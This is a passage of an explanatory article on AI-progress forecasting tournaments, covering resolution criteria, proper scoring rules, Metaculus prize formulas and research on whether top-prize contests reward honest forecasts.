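# Forecasting tournaments and prizes for accurate predictions of AI progress

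## What is a forecasting contest on AI progress, and how are forecasts scored?

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which entrants put probabilities on the same set of questions about the future, and an organiser ranks or pays them by accuracy once the answers are known. Most questions in tournaments on AI progress are about measurable outcomes, such as the best score on a test by a certain date, a company's revenue, or whether a developer will report that its model has crossed a risk threshold. The scoring formulas date back to work on weather forecasting in the 1950s. The political scientist Philip Tetlock later made tournaments famous by using them to find the best forecasters of geopolitical events.

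### One question, from wording to ruling

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey they set up to collect forecasts of AI progress in 2025, at a time when people who follow AI were arguing about whether progress had hit a wall. The survey ran on the website AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. One question was about the highest score that any AI system would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. It contains hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. When the survey opened, the best models solved 2% of them.

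The organisers' resolution criteria specify which systems count towards the best performance on FrontierMath and who measures it. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a parallel question on a prediction-market site, reproduces these criteria. Any AI system qualified, including its tools and supporting software, as long as it had no systematic unfair advantage over human mathematicians and its computing cost less than paying a human to do the same work. The organisers did not allow a model to answer many times while an automatic grader picked out the correct attempt, because nobody grades mathematicians that way. They could also adjust or discard a score if the problems had leaked into a model's training data.

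Traders on Manifold still disagreed about whether a score reported by OpenAI should count, which was for AI Digest to decide. OpenAI had reported 32% for a model running in the company's own setup. One trader said this was more than double what Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, had measured. That trader thought companies' own numbers were worthless because every company wants a high one. Another thought the criteria allowed exactly this kind of result.

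The resolution is the organiser's ruling on what the answer turned out to be, under criteria published beforehand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written together with the organisers, gives the resolution as 40.7%. The median forecast among the survey's 421 respondents was 40%. This close match is less impressive because a good part of the increase was public before the survey closed. OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey, with a reported score of 24%, already above the median of the forecasts entered by then.

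Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gave its own models in four categories, and two of these questions proved hard to resolve. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its rating scheme, dropped persuasion from it and changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In May Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the questions on these two categories ambiguous. Epoch AI's year-end table has no answer for persuasion but a Yes for CBRN. The median respondent had given that Yes a 30% chance, a forecast that scores fairly badly under a Yes ruling but would have gone unscored under an ambiguous one.

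Metaculus is an online platform that collects probability forecasts from thousands of people and publishes the combined figure. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators can resolve a question. They mark a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question no longer holds, for example because a company abolished the category the question was about. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score.

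### What a forecast looks like

On a yes/no question, a forecast is a single probability. For example, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. On a numeric question, the forecaster draws a curve over the possible values that is higher where the answer seems more likely. The area under the curve between two values is the probability the forecaster assigns to the answer falling between them.

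Some organisers split the range into bands instead. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, does this in *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The question is about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects. Entrants divide 100% probability among seven bands, and the answer is the score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 18 December. Just after the question opened in February, when the top score was 38.3%, the crowd gave a probability of 45% to the band from 55% to 65% and 0% to scores of 75% or above.

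Platforms also combine individual forecasts into one. The community prediction on Metaculus is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, because their errors partly cancel unless the whole group is biased in the same direction.

One test of such probabilities is calibration. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that if a forecaster is well calibrated, roughly 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen. A single question can't show this, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either answer, and even a few dozen questions show it poorly. Among 25 independent events that each have a 70% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 70% by about nine percentage points, almost the gap between 70% and 60%. The AI Digest survey is an even weaker test of calibration because it had only eleven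 questions, several of which were correlated.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. Someone who knows that about a third of such questions resolve Yes can answer 33% every time and be well calibrated without showing which questions are more likely to resolve Yes. A score also has to reward distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

### Scoring rules, and why the obvious one fails

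Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 had put 70% on the best FrontierMath score reaching at least 40% by the end of the year. The ruling was 40.7%, so the answer is Yes. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower is better. If the ruling had been 39.9%, the question would have resolved No and the same forecast would have scored 0.49, which is why people argue so hard about whose measurement counts. Published scores are not always directly comparable. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so a 70% forecast on a question that resolves Yes scores 0.18 there, on a scale that runs to 2 instead of 1.

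The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

A higher log score is better. The same forecaster, who gave Yes a 70% chance, gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 for the Yes and would have got ln 0.3 = −1.20 for a No. On numeric questions, the height of the forecast curve at the true value replaces the probability. Suppose two people centre their forecasts on 40%, but one spreads the probability evenly between 35% and 45% and the other between 10% and 70%. If the true value is 40.7%, the narrow curve is six times as high there, so the first forecaster scores better by ln 6, or about 1.8. If it is 50%, the first forecaster gave it no probability and would score minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this by adding a small uniform density to every curve.

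Why bother with squares and logarithms? A simpler rule would be to award each forecaster the probability they gave to the true outcome, so that 80% on a Yes earns 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows what goes wrong with the roll of a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so earns 0.72 on average under the simple rule, while one who says 5% earns 0.80. Going all the way to 0% would earn 0.83. The algebra is short. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected reward is

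qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

which is a straight line in p. Whenever q is above one half the line slopes upwards and the best report is 100%; whenever q is below one half the best report is 0%. Everyone with an opinion should claim to be certain. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, counts this linear score among the faulty rules that remain in common use.

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. With the Brier score, a person who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

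q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecast doesn't affect. The first term is zero only when p equals q. The log score has the same property, since its expected value, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this property in 1956.

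Metaculus rescales the log score to make it easier to read. Its Baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the outcome), so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28. Reporting 90% would earn 85 points on a Yes but lose 232 on a No, which lowers the expected score to +21. At 99%, the expected score falls to −34, because the forecaster would lose 564 points on a No and expects a No one time in five. Reporting 70% also lowers the expected score, but only to +24.

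Both rules are proper, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. If nine out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 99.9% chance gets a better average Brier score than one who gave each 75%, 0.100 against 0.113. The log score favours the second forecaster, −0.40 against −0.69, because a single miss at 99.9% scores nearly −7. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist however much data is collected, so an organiser has to decide which mistakes matter. Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events, so it prefers the log score for its sensitivity below 10% and above 90%.

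Many AI questions have the form "will this happen before that date?", and these can resolve early only as Yes. If a platform averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, a forecaster could exploit this by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the forecast later. An early Yes would give the forecaster a high average score, while a late No would do less harm because the average would include many low forecasts. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the question's whole scheduled life and counting the time after an early resolution as zero. As a result, a forecaster who was right can get a surprisingly small score.

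The averaging matters when interpreting a successful forecast. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), about an older mathematics benchmark, opened in December 2021 and resolved in January 2025 at 94.8%. The final community median was 95%, which is less impressive than it looks because the crowd could keep updating for three years. The crowd's Baseline score of 55.3 is better evidence, since the average on numeric questions was about 13 in late 2023. The crowd also earned a Peer score of 46.5. A Peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average of everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so they rank forecasters regardless of how easy the question was.

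### Four ways to reward a forecaster

The most direct arrangement is to pay every forecaster according to a proper score. Forecasters who want the highest average payment then do best by reporting what they actually believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that hardly anyone pays forecasters this way outside experimental labs. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, and it saves the organiser paperwork.

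Most contests give prizes to the best forecasters. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run by the popular blog Astral Codex Ten with Metaculus, offered $10,000 for forecasts on AI, politics and culture, and ranked entrants on the forecasts they had in place on 17 January. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Tournaments* page listed a $5,000 contest with 20 questions on the path of AI, open until January 2031.

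Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, rather than submitting probabilities, and the share price serves as the forecast. When a share that would pay $1 sells for 40 cents, the market's probability is about 40%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Hypermind (2026), a forecasting company that has run markets since 2014, combines a play-money market with a prize contest. It gives every trader the same amount of play money with no refills, then divides a few thousand euros a year among the best traders in proportion to their profits.

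The last arrangement is an unpaid public log, a dated record of forecasts that anyone can check later. The AI Digest survey is one example. In its successor, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers say they repeated the exercise because they had found it useful to write down their own forecasts and compare them with what happened. Metaculus also runs unpaid question series, with a leaderboard but no prize pool.

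Much of the sponsors' interest comes from worry about where AI is heading. Under its programme on risks from advanced AI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact. It later recommended $1,071,000 over two years, in *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, for a standing panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, studies how to make forecasts useful for high-stakes decisions. A funder or ministry that has to act before the outcome is known can do more with "30% by 2027" than with "soon", and can judge how far to trust the number if it comes with a track record.

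These scores are meant to measure what forecasters believe, but a prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when the scoring rule is proper. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. She thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, while he thinks it has a 90% chance and reports that. If she reports 80%, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she beats him if the event does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18, so she would lose a little money if she were paid by score, but by her own estimate it makes her four times as likely to win a single prize.

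## How do platforms turn scores into prize money?

The example of the two forecasters assumes a single prize. Organisers can also divide the money among many entrants, and the formula they choose determines how much more an entrant wins for a slightly better score.

Some platforms pay a fixed sum for each rank. Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus did this for readers who suggested the best questions for the 2026 contest, with prizes from $700 for the top contributor down to $150. Metaculus also paid forecasters by rank in its 2020 tournament on AI progress. Entrants know in advance what each place is worth, but the winner gets the same prize whether they finish far ahead or barely ahead.

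Platforms can also pay in proportion to the score, as Hypermind does with its traders' profits. Metaculus considered this for its tournaments and found that everyone would get a very small portion of the pool. To give good forecasters more, an organiser can make the payment rise faster than the score. If one forecaster has twice the score of the only other entrant, proportional shares are 67% and 33%. Squaring the scores first changes the shares to 80% and 20%, and cubing the scores changes them to 89% and 11%. Microprediction's *Prizes* describes such a rule on a platform for predicting live data. The rule subtracts a threshold from each contestant's score and raises the remainder to an exponent, which the organisers adjust from time to time.

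### The Peer score, and which forecasts count

Metaculus bases its prizes on the Peer score, which is 100 times a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the other forecasters, with the subtraction done first. Suppose three people forecast a question that resolves Yes. Ana gave Yes an 80% chance, Ben 60% and Caro 30%, so their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −1.204. The average of Ben's and Caro's scores is −0.857, which gives Ana a Peer score of +63.4. Ben gets +20.3 and Caro −83.7.

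These add up to zero, as Peer scores on a question always do. A Peer score is the average of a forecaster's leads over each of the others, and Ana's lead over Ben is also Ben's deficit against Ana, so every pair cancels in the total. Subtracting the others' average doesn't give anyone a reason to misreport on a single question. Ana can't change Ben's or Caro's log score, so she still maximizes her expected Peer score by stating what she believes.

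When Metaculus averages scores over time, a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. In Metaculus's example, which uses its Baseline score, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps 70% on the fourth, and moves to 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Coverage is the share of a question's life during which a forecaster has a forecast standing, here 80%. With Peer scores, the zero for a missing day treats an absent forecaster as average, so anyone who expects to beat the average has reason to start early.

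A snapshot contest counts only the forecasts standing at one moment. The ACX/Metaculus contest awards its $10,000 this way. People can keep updating all year, but forecasts made after the January cut-off affect only the site's leaderboards. This makes the contest much less work for entrants. The year before, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten had called Tetlock's contests a huge amount of work because entrants can keep updating.

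Time-averaged and snapshot contests reward different skills. Suppose a developer announces a model in June that nearly settles a question about a benchmark. Entrants in a time-averaged contest can gain by updating their forecasts within hours, whereas a contest that scores only a January snapshot rewards those who had already predicted the result. A sponsor who wants to find people with foresight should probably prefer the snapshot, while one who wants a current forecast all year has to pay for updates.

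### The squared rule

In March 2024 Metaculus adopted the rule it still uses. It adds up a forecaster's Peer scores over all the questions in a tournament, with zero for any the forecaster skipped. If the total S is positive, the forecaster's share of the prize pool is

share = S² ÷ (the sum of S² over everyone with a positive total)

A forecaster with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, the post in which Metaculus announced the change, works through a tournament with five forecasters, 30 questions and $1,000:

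| Forecaster | Peer score per question | Questions forecast | Total | Total squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | 30 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | $762 (76.2%) |
| B | +40 | 15 | 600 | 360,000 | $190 (19.0%) |
| C | +10 | 30 | 300 | 90,000 | $48 (4.8%) |
| D | −20 | 30 | −600 | – | $0 |
| E | −50 | 30 | −1,500 | – | $0 |

B forecasts as well as A but joined halfway through, so B has half of A's total score and gets a quarter of A's prize. Proportional shares would have given A, B and C $571, $286 and $143. The example is slightly simplified, because the five forecasters' fixed scores add up to zero only over the whole tournament. On each question, they add up to −20 before B joins and +20 afterwards.

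Actual payouts follow the same curve. In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus ran a $30,000 contest for bots, which are AI systems that submit forecasts without a human deciding them. According to Metaculus's leaderboard, the top bot scored 3,833 and won $4,477, or 15% of the pool. The runner-up's score was 11% lower and its prize 20% lower. A bot that scored 700 won $149. In the next quarter's contest, the top bot scored 4,020 and the second 2,737. The winner received $9,658, about a third of another $30,000 pool, according to Metaculus. The winner's share therefore depends on how close the other bots' scores are, as well as on the formula.

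Adding up scores can also overreward forecasters when questions are related. Results on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster who happens to be right about one may be right about five and collect points five times. Metaculus can give such questions less weight. Under the rules of its contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, for example, three exchange-rate forecasts in one group would each get a weight of one third, so that the group counts as one question.

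Metaculus describes the squared rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. But each extra point adds more prize money than the last, and a prize can't fall below zero, which could tempt some entrants to gamble.

### Why Metaculus dropped the exponential rule

Metaculus had used an exponential rule since 2021. It was based on the Relative score, the logarithm of a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome divided by the crowd's median probability for it. Metaculus added up these scores and calculated each entrant's "take":

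take = coverage × e^(total Relative score)

Each entrant's share of the pool was their take divided by everyone's takes combined.

The formula comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that a gambler's money grows as fast as possible over many rounds. Suppose the crowd gave the actual outcome 40% and a forecaster gave it 80%. The forecaster's Relative score is ln 2, and its exponential is 2. A gambler who bet at the crowd's odds, splitting their money between Yes and No according to the forecaster's probabilities, would have doubled it. Adding scores before taking the exponential multiplies these factors together, so the take compounds from question to question like reinvested winnings.

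Compounding also makes the leader's advantage grow with the number of questions. With equal coverage, someone who outscores a rival by 0.1 per question gets 2.7 times as much money after 10 questions, 20 times as much after 30, and about 22,000 times as much after 100. Under the squared rule, the ratio between two forecasters' prizes doesn't depend on the number of questions if their average scores are steady and positive. In some tournaments under the exponential rule, one person won more than 90% of the pool. Sylvain writes that this discouraged entrants who had fallen behind early. Many users also found the old system too complex.

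In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain recalculated the payouts of past tournaments to compare possible replacements for the exponential rule. Under that rule, the top forecaster got 41% of the pool on average, and the top ten together got 61%. With squared Peer scores, those shares would have been 21% and 73%. The share going to second through tenth place would have risen from 20% to 52%. Most of that increase would have come from the winner's share, and the rest from forecasters below tenth place, whose share would have dropped from 39% to 27%.

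Under the old rule, everyone with some coverage won something, because e raised to any power is positive. In an example that Metaculus published in 2022, a forecaster with a total of −0.89 still received $45 out of $1,000. The new rule pays nothing for a negative total, but zero is now easier to reach. A Peer score of zero means matching the average score of the other forecasters, whereas a Relative score of zero meant matching the crowd's median, which most forecasters can't do consistently.

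The recalculation assumes that people would have made the same forecasts under either rule, but they might have forecast differently because the new rule changes how much they lose by joining late. Under the new rule, someone who joins a tenth of the way through gets 81% of the prize they would have earned by taking part from the start, and someone who joins halfway gets 25%. The old rule gave a typical good forecaster 86% and 39%. The new percentages are the squares of 0.9 and 0.5, so they are the same for everyone, as long as the field is large enough that one entrant barely affects the total. Under an exponential rule, better forecasters lose a larger fraction of their prize by joining late. Sylvain rejected one exponential variant that left a good forecaster only 3% for joining halfway.

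Sylvain also tested what happens when an organiser adds questions that everybody gets right, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster averages a Baseline score of +40 and a Peer score of +20 over 30 questions. Adding five easy questions raises the Baseline total from 1,200 to 1,700, but the Peer total stays at 600 because everyone does equally well on them. If Metaculus squared Baseline scores to set prizes, a forecaster with 1,200 points would earn four times as much as one with 600. After both gained 500 points from the easy questions, the ratio would fall to 2.4. Of the rules that Sylvain compared, only squared Peer scores left the payouts unchanged.

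Copying the community prediction is a problem under both rules. Under the exponential rule, a program that only copied it had a Relative score of zero and a take equal to its coverage. Metaculus calculated that such a program would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the pool. Ten friends each running one could have won most of the money. From November 2021 Metaculus therefore hid the community prediction at the start of each question, and in those tournaments it counted coverage only during this hidden period. A more sophisticated program could enter 50% while the community prediction was hidden and copy it afterwards. Metaculus estimated that hiding the prediction for 20% to 30% of a question's duration would have put even that program in the bottom half of the field. Peer scores still require a hidden period, because the community prediction, and therefore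 anyone who copies it, usually beats the average forecaster.

### What the pools are worth to an entrant

The Metaculus Cup, the regular contest for human forecasters, has a fairly small pool of $5,000 for the round from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027. Metaculus will add $2,500 if the community prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Sponsored contests can be larger. The one that Metaculus ran with Bridgewater in early 2026 had a pool of $30,000. *Labor Automation Tournament* announces $35,000 for a contest on AI and employment, but forecasters will not receive their $30,000 of it before 2031. For bots, *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* lists a pool of $50,000 for each of three seasons a year, plus $1,000 contests every two weeks.

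Most entrants win nothing. For tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus raised its minimum prize from $10 to $50, and it redistributes any smaller prizes to forecasters with higher scores. Under the Metaculus (2025) competition rules, winners pay their own taxes and fees. The rules also disqualify anyone who enters twice, because a person could otherwise collect two prizes by submitting identical forecasts from two accounts.

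The Metaculus Cup series began with $3,500 in prizes for forecasts and $1,500 for comments (christian, 2025, *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool*). With a $50 minimum prize, the forecasting money can pay at most 70 people. The summer 2025 Cup had 551 entrants, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, so at least 87% of them got no money for their forecasts.

But many of those entrants hardly took part. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective*, a blogger's account of a 2023 predecessor of the Cup, counts more than 800 participants but only 78 who answered at least a quarter of the questions. If 78 active people shared $3,500, they would average $45 each. The Cup adds about four questions a week for four months, which makes roughly 65. At half an hour per question, including updates, an entrant would spend just over 30 hours and earn an average of about $1.40 an hour. Halving either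 the number of questions or the time spent on each would bring the estimate nearer $3. The squared rule gives most of the money to the top finishers, so a typical active entrant should expect less than the average, and quite possibly nothing.

The ACX contest pays even less on average because so many people enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports 2,975 participants in the 2025 edition, while Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports 4,557. Split equally, the $10,000 would come to between $2 and $3.50 each. The winner, Peter Wildeford, got only about $100, as did the others Astral Codex Ten congratulated, including a bot in eleventh place. The contest had 33 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, so spending 15 minutes on each would take about eight hours. By that estimate, the winner earned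 about $12 an hour and the average entrant earned 25 to 40 cents an hour.

A contest can pay much better when fewer people are eligible for prizes. In late 2025, Metaculus and the research organisation RAND ran a 21-question contest in which only undergraduates could win money. Metaculus's rules set aside $7,000 for accurate forecasts, and RAND lists a top prize of $927. If the top winner spent an hour on each question, that prize works out to about $44 an hour.

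## Does a prize for the top forecasters reward honest forecasts?

In the earlier example of two forecasters and one event, a single prize for the best score gives a forecaster a reason to be dishonest. He reports 90%, and she believes 80%. If she reports 80%, her chance of winning is 20%, but if she reports anything above 90%, it rises to 80%. Reporting 91% would be enough if she knew his number, but she usually has to guess it, so 100% is safer.

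In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically extremise, which means reporting a probability nearer 0 or 1 than they believe. Well-calibrated people can therefore look overconfident. If they report 95% whenever they believe 80%, the events they call 95% likely will happen only 80% of the time. A reader who knows how much each forecaster exaggerates can correct for it, but the amount depends on how much each one wants to win.

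With more than two entrants, an honest forecaster can be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is exactly right. If she reported 0% or 100%, she would have a 50% chance of winning.

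On numeric questions, a forecaster can sometimes gain most from a small misreport. Witkowski and colleagues consider a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a prize for the closest of three guesses. If all three forecasters guess 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them switches to 0.49, that person wins almost half the time, because 0.49 is the closest guess to nearly every number below 0.5. Switching to 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

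Contest rules are incentive compatible if honest reporting gives each entrant the best chance of the prize, and strictly so if every other report gives a lower chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one where the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, is strictly incentive compatible. With one yes/no question and the other entrants' forecasts held fixed, any forecast a person submits will win in both cases, win only on a Yes, win only on a No, or never win. There are infinitely many probabilities they might believe but only these four results, so many different forecasts must lead to the same result. An entrant who believes one of those forecasts has the same chance of winning if they report another. Adding questions increases the number of possible results, but it remains finite.

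This theorem doesn't establish how far entrants' forecasts would depart from their beliefs, or how much entrants would gain by it. In a contest with hundreds of questions, the gain might be too small for anyone to bother.

### Do more questions make honesty pay?

Many people who run forecasting contests have assumed that a prize for the top forecasters rewards honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) call this belief folklore in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, and quote the probability theorist David Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'" The reasoning is that exaggeration lowers a forecaster's expected score and makes the total more variable. Over many independent questions, the expected losses add up while much of the luck cancels out.

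Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, tested this by simulating contests under the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time. One entrant, who knew the exact distribution from which each numeric answer would be drawn, competed against 30 less accurate opponents. In a contest with five questions, this entrant finished in the top three 13.46% of the time by reporting honestly. Pure luck would have given 9.7%, so perfect knowledge helps little in a contest that short. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each simulated figure comes from 5,000 contests and has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the gain from distorting forecasts is probably real, but the difference between 16.2% and 17.3% could be chance.

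After about ten questions, the gain from distorting one forecast became much smaller. This is weak evidence that longer contests encourage honesty, because any single question matters less in them and an entrant can distort several. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest with 100 entrants and 30 numeric questions. The perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while entrants who centred their curves slightly away from the truth did so about 15% of the time. Those entrants' scores were worse on average but more variable, and only an unusually high score reaches the top five. The simulation doesn't show how much the perfect forecaster could have gained by distorting, because the other entrants differed from the perfect forecaster in several ways.

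Honest forecasters did worse on yes/no questions. In a simulated contest with ten questions and 35 entrants, five skilled forecasters each took the question they thought closest to 50% and changed their answer at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, behind even the unskilled ones. Entrants were ranked by Brier score, under which the penalty is always 0.25 for a 50% forecast and either 0 or 1 for the gamble. The log score penalizes such gambles much more heavily. Moving a forecast from 50% to 90% raises the score by 0.59 if the event happens and lowers it by 1.61 if it doesn't, and the penalty for forecasting 0% for something that happens is infinite.

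A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite temptation, to hedge by reporting probabilities nearer to the other entrants' forecasts. Suppose a contest has 20 yes/no questions, each with a true probability of either 25% or 75%. One forecaster knows which is which, and everyone else answers 50% throughout. With Brier scoring, the informed forecaster wins by reporting honestly as long as no more than seven outcomes go against her, which has a probability of 89.8%. If she moves halfway towards the others, to 37.5% and 62.5%, she can still win with eight outcomes against her, and she wins 95.9% of the time. If she reports 49% and 51%, she can win with nine against her, and she wins 98.6% of the time. However, those last forecasts worsen her expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.245, and readers learn almost nothing from them about what she knows.

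Monroe and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, one forecaster, the leader, also knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing. When everyone else is roughly honest, the leader does strictly better by reporting the midpoint between the truth and 50% than by being roughly honest, however many questions there are. With at least 32 questions, for example, a leader who knows that the probabilities are 90% should report 70%. This refutes the folklore as a general claim, although the proof concerns the size of the misreport, not the size of the gain. In the 25%/75% example, an honest leader would have a more than 99% chance of winning a contest with 100 questions. Hedging would raise that chance by less than one percentage point, so a leader who cared at all about her score or her reputation for accuracy might not do it.

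The same paper gives conditions under which two competitors will be nearly honest. Each must be uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes that the final gap in their scores could vary widely. Each must also think the race is fairly close, giving themselves roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. In a close race, every extra point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so trying to win is almost the same as trying to score well. The largest misreport that could still make sense then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. But adding questions also tends to widen the gap between the better forecaster and the worse one, until the race is no longer close.

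Most contests have more than two serious competitors. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that a typical contest has a group of good forecasters followed by a long tail of weaker ones. Each good forecaster has to beat the highest score among the others, which is probably partly due to luck, so even good forecasters have reason to extremise.

### A winner who modelled his opponents

In at least one well-documented case, a winner did this on purpose. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of the teams. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to his employer Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He told Kaggle in an interview that he had modelled the games and the other entrants'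 likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which carried prizes.

*wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that reprints part of the interview, reports that after 10,000 simulated tournaments he put his chance of a top-five place at 15% if he submitted his honest probabilities and 25% if he optimised. The second figure is for two entries, which the rules allowed, so the extra entry may explain some of the improvement. His win is weak evidence that the strategy worked, since by his estimate it would miss the top five three times out of four. Still, his case shows that a capable forecaster can find it worthwhile to submit something other than his best estimates.

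In slides about the 2015 edition, Arfa (2015), who finished 79th out of 341 teams, had already advised future entrants to gamble more by manually adjusting their predictions for a few games. He wrote that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this.

The harm to the sponsor depends on the contest's purpose. If the aim is to identify the best forecasters, gambling lets lucky entrants rank among them. If the aim is a good combined forecast, exaggeration may help. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Averaging tends to produce probabilities that are too close to 50%, and exaggeration partly offsets this. But better methods of combining forecasts already correct for this and can use honest reports. Strategic entrants also study their opponents, which takes time they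 could have spent on the questions.

### What the squared rule rewards

Metaculus spreads its prizes more widely than Kaggle, in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score. It considers this close to proper if there are enough independent questions. The rest of this subsection is a derivation from the published formulas that suggests how many questions are enough and why independence matters.

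For any uncertain total S,

expected S² = (expected S)² + variance of S

Honest reporting maximises the expected score, and therefore the first term. Exaggeration lowers the first term but can raise the second. With many prizewinners, one entrant barely affects the sum of everyone's squared totals, so her expected prize is roughly proportional to her expected squared total, counting negative totals as zero.

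Suppose a forecaster believes that each question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes, while the rest of the field scores on average what a 60% forecast would. If she reports 80%, her Peer score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) = +28.8 on a Yes and 100 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −69.3 on a No, for an expected score of +9.2 per question. If she reports 88% instead, she gets +38.3 or −120.4, and her expected score falls to +6.6. Over 20 independent questions, the exaggerated reports still raise her expected prize by about 25%, but over 100 they lower it by about a fifth. With 100 questions, her best report is about 82%, which raises her expected prize by only 2% compared with reporting 80%. Exaggerating helps less as questions are added because her squared expected score grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to the number.

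Her reason to exaggerate doesn't shrink if the outcomes are correlated. In the extreme case, where all the questions are copies of one another, her total is her score on one question multiplied by the number of questions. Both terms then grow with the square of that number, so a hundred copies give her the same reason to exaggerate as a single question.

Most related questions fall somewhere between these extremes. If her scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then N questions reduce the role of luck only as much as

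N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
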